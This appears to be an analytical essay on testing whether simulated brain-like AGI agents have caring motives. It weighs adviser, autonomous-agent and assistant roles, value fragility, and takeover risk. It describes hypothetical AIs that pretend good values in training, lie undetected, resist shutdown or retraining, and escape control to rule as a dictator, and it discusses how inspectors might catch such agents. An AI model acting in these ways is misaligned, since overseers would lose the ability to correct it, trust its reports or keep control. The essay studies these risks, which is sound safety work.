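Byrnes describes a spectrum of ways to use a simbox. At one end, researchers start with a theory of why an agent should turn out caring and use tests to check it. At the other, they try things and keep whatever passes. Vanessa Kosoy, who is working towards a mathematical proof of AGI safety, is close to the first end, although Byrnes is pessimistic about that project. Cannell expects researchers to settle mostly for trial and error, since that is how deep learning advanced.

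Theory can make a pass much stronger evidence that a candidate is good. In the earlier example, only 2 of 100 candidates were good. If a sound theory raised that to 50, an average of 2.5 bad candidates would pass by luck along with the 50 good ones, and the share of passing candidates that were bad would fall from 71% to 5%. Testers can also use a theory to identify the situations most likely to expose a failure.

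A success criterion could therefore require an account of how the drives produce the behavior, including predictions made before the test. For example, if pride from Approval Reward keeps agents honest in private, agents without that reward should lie more when nobody can catch them, even if they had kind upbringings. If they stay just as honest, the designers don't understand why their agents behave well and have little basis for predicting what the agents will do outside the simbox.

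### Looking at the motives

Testers who could read an agent's thoughts might distinguish private pride from fear of exposure without arranging perfect secrecy. Cannell suggests listening to the agent's inner monologue and training other AI systems to examine particular moments in more detail. Inspecting every important decision might take too many resources, so testers would probably concentrate on moments when the agent is tempted.

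A critic in the LessWrong discussion agreed that behaviour alone "just isn't that informative". But the critic doubted that an inner monologue would reveal much more, because people have urges, images and snap judgments that they never put into words. Cannell replied that a monologue is only meant to be an easily obtained summary. Byrnes also likes the idea of using a monologue, but doesn't think it guarantees that testers will notice everything important. His own monologue is full of invented terms that mean something only to him, and he uses the same words for very different thoughts.

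Testers could measure how well inspection works by training some agents with known bad motives and hiding them among the others. Suppose the inspectors catch 90% of these agents and wrongly accuse 10% of the caring ones. Without a theory, a specification that had passed one simbox test was 71% likely to be bad. If its agents then passed an inspection, and the inspectors' mistakes were unrelated to errors in the simbox test, that probability would fall to about 21%. It would fall less if naturally callous agents were harder to recognise than the ones the testers had trained.

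## What job the AGI is meant to do, and why proponents disagree

Researchers who disagree about the three standards often have different jobs in mind for the AGI, so they worry about different flaws. A 21% chance that a specification is bad would be alarming if its agents were going to run the world, but it might be acceptable if they only answered questions and people checked the answers.

### Adviser, ruler or assistant

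In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sets three conditions for any plan. Programmers must know how to give the AGI the motives it needs. The AGI must help protect the world from dangerous superintelligence within months, since other groups will soon have AGIs too. And people must be willing to carry out the plan.

Most useful work an AGI could do would not provide the needed protection. Byrnes would be pleased if one group safely used its AGI to cure cancer, but he asks what the next group would do with its own. Sooner or later, some group will either lose control of an AGI or use one to prevent such a loss of control. Byrnes has looked for a self-contained engineering problem whose solution would end the danger, but hasn't found one.

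Byrnes tentatively favours an adviser, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, work out what people could do about superintelligence, and tell them even if they didn't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse.

People could put up with a tactless or obsessive adviser, as they do with many human experts, but a flattering one would be much more dangerous. Byrnes points out that AI safety specialists disagree about which plans would work, so a bad plan can evidently convince an expert. An AGI that mainly wanted to please its listeners would give them a plan that sounded good, whether or not it would work.

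The adviser therefore has to be more truthful than most people, which is the Improvement standard applied to a single trait. It also has to meet the Robustness standard for that trait, because an adviser that knows far more than its listeners can nearly always lie without being caught. And it needs enough concern for the future that it doesn't neglect the important problems, but not so much that it might escape and deal with them itself. Byrnes thinks this balance is possible because some people seem to have it.

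Even an honest and correct adviser could fail if nobody believed it. A record of good forecasts or mathematical results might help it convince people. Superhuman persuasion might too, but it would be disastrous in an adviser with bad motives.

An autonomous agent would act on its own conclusions. Byrnes expects it to escape human control and then stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence, perhaps by drastic and illegal means. He is fairly confident that a competent agent could do this. The hope is that it would then interfere very little, or hand over power to some better process.

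This job demands the most of the agent's motives. If an adviser has a slightly wrong idea of a good life, people can reject its suggestions, but an autonomous agent could impose the same idea on everyone permanently. It would also invent new technology and might improve itself, so its circumstances would change more than an adviser's. The Robustness standard is necessary here but probably not sufficient. An agent that scored 55 in every condition would meet a minimum of 40, but a kinder agent could never replace it, so designers would also want the Improvement standard.

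An assistant would help people with whatever they were already doing. Researchers often call such an AI "corrigible", which usually means that it lets people correct it and shut it down. Its designers could accept a lack of sympathy, or even very strange motives, if it followed instructions safely. It would still need to meet the Robustness standard, but testers would measure whether it refused chances to seize power, rather than how kind it was.

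The Matching standard could be harmful if the AGI is meant to be an assistant. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. An AGI that faithfully reproduced human motives might therefore resist being shut down or retrained.

Byrnes thinks an assistant would be harder to build and less useful than an adviser. Few people are working to protect the world from superintelligence, so helping people with their existing projects mostly wouldn't protect it. An assistant with an ordinary idea of helpfulness would also agree to disagree when it should keep arguing. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue replies that some flattery is tolerable if people can check the assistant's work. The pessimist doubts that any task people can check would be enough to protect the world.

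| Job | Flaws people could tolerate | Dangerous flaws | Standard required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Tactlessness, odd interests | Flattery, secret lies, a wish to take over | Improvement and Robustness, for honesty |
| Autonomous agent | Very few | Lasting mistakes about what is good for people | Improvement and Robustness, for care |
| Assistant | Little sympathy, strange motives | Resisting correction, seizing power | Robustness, for refusing power |

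An AGI may not stay in the job its designers chose. An adviser that starts acting on its own initiative becomes an autonomous agent. Anyone who thinks this is likely has reason to test advisers by the stricter standard for autonomous agents from the start.

### Are nearly right values worthless?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that human value is "fragile". An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one wonderful experience forever. An AI that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone in a simulation. One that didn't value consciousness might create a flourishing world in which nobody felt anything.

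To see why a small flaw might matter so much, suppose the best possible future is worth 100 points and a worthless one 0. An agent rates a thousand ordinary futures, each to within 5 points of its true value. If it picks the future it rates highest, the result is at most 10 points worse than the best one available.

Now suppose the agent can also choose from a million futures that depend on technology nobody has imagined. Nearly all of them are worthless, but the agent overrates ten of the worthless ones by 200 points, so it will choose one of those ten. A more capable agent can consider more futures, so it is more likely to find one it badly overrates.

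In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace replied that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom. But software that learns faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. An AI that learns values from many examples might likewise get them slightly wrong without missing any completely.

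Grace would expect the errors in the invented example to stay small. The faces are only weak evidence for this, because the software produces faces like the ones it learned from, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about futures unlike anything in an AI's experience. Grace also accepts that an AI might only pretend to share our values during training, in which case its real values could be almost anything. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) is a point-by-point rebuttal.

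Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a somewhat different argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith presents it, they argue that current training methods give AIs a tangle of alien drives, that the future such an AI would like best would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could bring that future about.

Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the older argument about fragility, because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love and fun but not music. But an AGI with edited human drives would be a deliberate attempt at a near miss, so the older argument may be the more relevant one for Byrnes's proposal.

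### Would people pass?

People's values differ, and Grace expects some differences to remain however long people reflect. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and Grace argues that if an AI's values fell within it, letting the AI shape the future would be no worse on average than letting other people do so.

In "An even deeper atheism" (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the argument from fragility applies to people too. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of blissful simulations, which Yudkowsky considers a disaster. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that moral systems agree about ordinary matters such as giving to charity but diverge in extreme cases. Taken to extremes, one system might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while another might have everyone singing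 hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

Carlsmith argues that, taken to its extreme, this reasoning would mean nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he thinks comparing people with AI shows how much of the danger comes from giving any one agent unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and checks and balances have helped them live together.

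This is a problem for anyone who rejects human-like AGI because of fragility but would trust a human ruler. If small differences in values ruin the future, most people would ruin it too, and if they don't, an AGI could differ somewhat from us without causing a disaster. The remaining question is how large the AGI's differences would be, since people resemble one another much more closely than an AGI is likely to resemble any of them.

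Carlsmith warns that even with many AGIs with different values, we could fare badly if none of them cared about people. One reader replied that adding powerful beings with different values can't always be bad, since ordinary population growth does the same thing. They doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power. But they conceded that AIs might be more warlike than people or unite against humans.

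In a related essay, Carlsmith separates two fears about AIs with strange values. The AIs might kill people and take their property, or they might use their own resources for things we find pointless. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their money on paperclips and fill their garages with them, which a liberal society would allow.

If he is right, an AGI doesn't have to share our idea of a good future as long as it respects our lives, property and choices. Testers could measure that respect by counting how often an agent overrides others for its own purposes. Byrnes's Approval Reward seems a better source of such respect than Sympathy Reward, which doesn't depend on whether people consent.

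Respect for property would protect people less from an agent that controlled almost everything, because the agent could decide who owned what. Carlsmith admits that the ethics of boundaries has many hard cases. For instance, people should be free to do as they like with their own computers, but perhaps not to torture a digital mind on one.

### Refusing to take over

Carlsmith argues that safe motives need not be very human-like, by which he means built from human concepts. An AI that wanted to maximize paperclips, and understood "paperclip" as we do, would have human-like motives in this sense. Byrnes wants drives resembling the ones behind human compassion, which is a much more specific requirement. Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't directly contradict Byrnes, but it suggests that a safe assistant could do without such drives.

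In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI tries to take over depends on how much it wants the power it would gain, weighed against how satisfied it is with its other options, how strongly it objects to the methods required, and how much it fears failure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so extra power would always be useful. Carlsmith replies that such a drive gives the AI a reason to seize power, but that this reason need not outweigh everything else, especially if people have left the AI few opportunities.

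He gives the example of two AIs that never lie during training. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", which requires the same behaviour in every training situation but differs from honesty in some unusual cases. The second AI's motive is alien, but that is catastrophic only if the AI meets one of those cases and schmonesty then allows it to seize power.

Carlsmith thinks that rejecting attempts to seize power is more like recognizing a cat, while designing the best possible future is more like producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can recognize most new pictures of cats even if it makes mistakes that no person would make. Producing the most cat-like image is harder, because any flaw in the classifier's concept of a cat will affect the result. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest options and chooses among the rest for other reasons,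 without trying to be as honest as possible.

This is a good argument for using a lower standard for assistants than for autonomous agents. But Carlsmith concedes several difficulties. An AI with enough ways to take over might find one that broke none of its rules, even if they were the best rules human morality could provide. An absolute prohibition might make it too cautious to be useful, so he prefers strong but limited objections, which a large enough gain could outweigh. An AI might also behave well in training to get a chance to seize power later.

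A more basic problem is that highly intelligent minds may tend to want independence, which would make it hard to build one that stays obedient permanently. Carlsmith thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to refuse power if they have strange drives and are smarter than any human. He hopes earlier AIs can help researchers find a better approach.

That hope partly explains why Carlsmith favours assistants more than Byrnes does. Carlsmith mainly discusses AIs trained by today's methods. These AIs learn human concepts early and follow instructions fairly well, even in unfamiliar situations. He expects a stage when AIs are useful for safety research but still have few ways to take over. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to pass through any such stage very quickly, which would leave little time to use an assistant's help.

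### Copying part of human kindness

Nate Soares argues that human kindness depends on many accidents of evolution. Kindness helped our ancestors raise more children, presumably by making alliances easier. A reputation for honesty might have had the same effect without making anyone kind.

Kind creatures can still differ in how many of each other's goals they adopt, how long they forgive, and which kinds of cheating they notice. Power corrupts people in ways we know about, but an AI with slightly different kindness might be corrupted in a way nobody had thought to guard against. Empathy may also depend on people using the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, and an AI might not be built that way.

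Soares's last concern is what an AI would do when it noticed inconsistencies in its own motives. Suppose it finds that it is kind only when it can see a smiling person. It could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or decide that the feeling makes no sense and get rid of it. A small difference in how it thinks about the problem could determine which it does.

Byrnes agrees that trying to evolve kindness again would be a bad idea, and he doesn't want to copy human drives exactly. But he thinks that if researchers understood how the drives work, they could adapt them to a different body and upbringing, or find another way to get similar results. Another of Soares's critics added that programmers would need to understand only how human minds work now, not the accidents that made them that way. This critic also expected an agent that approved of its own altruism to avoid changing itself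 in ways that would remove that altruism.

These replies answer the concern about accidents of history well. They are less convincing about self-reflection, because an AI has to approve of its altruism before it has a reason to protect it. Adapting the drives also requires knowing which details matter. Researchers could test this in a simbox by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the agents were still kind as adults. For example, they could give agents separate machinery for understanding themselves and others.

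Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks a long list of accidents weakens Soares's case. If ten features of human life each made people a little kinder, there are probably many ways to produce some kindness. A very powerful AI might need only a little, since people could still live well if it used a millionth of its resources to give weaker beings what they wanted.

Soares answered that such an AI could use those resources in many ways, most of them bad for us. For example, it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful wishers survived. So even the weakest useful form of kindness has to include some understanding of what people would want on reflection. This understanding matters less for an adviser, because people can ask it to explain a suggestion before they act on it.

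### What Byrnes's argument from human possibility proves

Byrnes reasons that sufficiently human-like AGIs can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, nothing anyone builds will help. The second claim is right if people count as bringing about a good future when they build an AGI much kinder than themselves and it succeeds where they would have failed. But the first claim is then less reassuring, because human-like AGIs might also succeed only by building something better than themselves.

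Byrnes's argument also concerns only whether human-like AGIs could reach a good future, not how likely they are to do so. If people left to themselves would reach one in one attempt out of twenty, human-like AGIs in the same position presumably would too, and the argument would be sound even though 95% of attempts failed. AGIs also probably wouldn't be in the same position, because billions of people shape the future, each with very little power, while a single AGI might have nearly all of it.

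Byrnes uses the argument only to justify a search. The argument gives a good reason to study the whole human range, but little reason to build an AGI from a specification that only reproduces that range.

### Time and rivals

How long researchers have to search depends on when AGI arrives and how complicated the human drives are. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* reports that in 2022 Cannell put a 75% chance on AGI by 2032, while Byrnes guessed that the necessary ideas might take 5 to 30 years, and making them work another 5 to 10.

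Byrnes expected AGI later than Cannell did, but felt more rushed. He thought human social instincts might include about thirty separate innate reactions, and guessed that Cannell expected more like five. Cannell was also more optimistic that existing neuroscience would help, while Byrnes complained that most of it didn't answer his questions. A good imitation of human altruism might soon be ready to test if there are only five reactions, but insisting on a complete one could take too long if there are thirty.

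Cannell's warning against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good depends on how likely rivals are to act first. Suppose a group's specification has a 30% chance of producing a disastrous agent now, and further testing and repair would gradually reduce this. Each month, there is also some chance that a rival releases a ruthless AGI. After *m* months, the total risk is

total risk = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ × (1 − *r*)

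where *q* is the monthly risk from rivals and *r* is the remaining risk from the group's own specification. The numbers below are invented.

| Months of further work | Specification's own risk | Total risk if *q* is 5% | Total risk if *q* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 31% | 22% |
| 6 | 15% | 38% | 20% |
| 12 | 12% | 52% | 22% |

With a 5% monthly risk from rivals, the group does best to release its agent immediately, but with a 1% risk it should wait about six months. Two groups could therefore agree about a specification's test results and still disagree about whether to use it.

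The calculation assumes that releasing the agent ends the danger from rivals. An autonomous agent might end it by force. An adviser or an assistant would end it only if people used its help to stop the rivals, so releasing one early achieves less. The argument for early release is therefore strongest for an autonomous agent, whose mistakes would be hardest to correct.

Byrnes asks readers not to start their own AGI project in the hope that a more careful group will get ahead. He says that many existing projects, including OpenAI and his own employer, Astera, began by intending to be more careful than others, and he thinks the growing number of projects has made the situation worse. Most groups working towards brain-like AGI are also committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly, so a careful group may not keep a lead for long.

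### What people would accept

A demanding standard does not protect anyone if the people building AGI ignore it. Byrnes expects most of them to dismiss the risk of extinction or to think that a simple plan will prevent it. A team with either view might use a reward function that someone had already written and tested, but would probably refuse to spend a year on tests it considered pointless. This is a reason to make the tests quick and cheap, but not to lower the pass mark.

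Byrnes says human-like social instincts have the advantage of being easy to explain and having broad appeal, sometimes even among people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. He thinks people would be fairly comfortable with an AGI adviser whose temperament was within the human range, if on the nerdy side. People who don't believe in extinction risk might still ask it how AI will affect the world, and possibly believe a gloomy answer. These are impressions from conversations, and the wider public may react differently.

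Byrnes thinks an autonomous agent could win support too, if its makers described it as an AGI that wants a great future or has the motives of an unusually kind person. He expects such an agent to become a global dictator, at least for a while, but notes that its programmers could approve the plan without expecting this. Such support may be enough to get the agent built, but people who gave it because they expected a kind helper wouldn't have agreed to be ruled by the agent.
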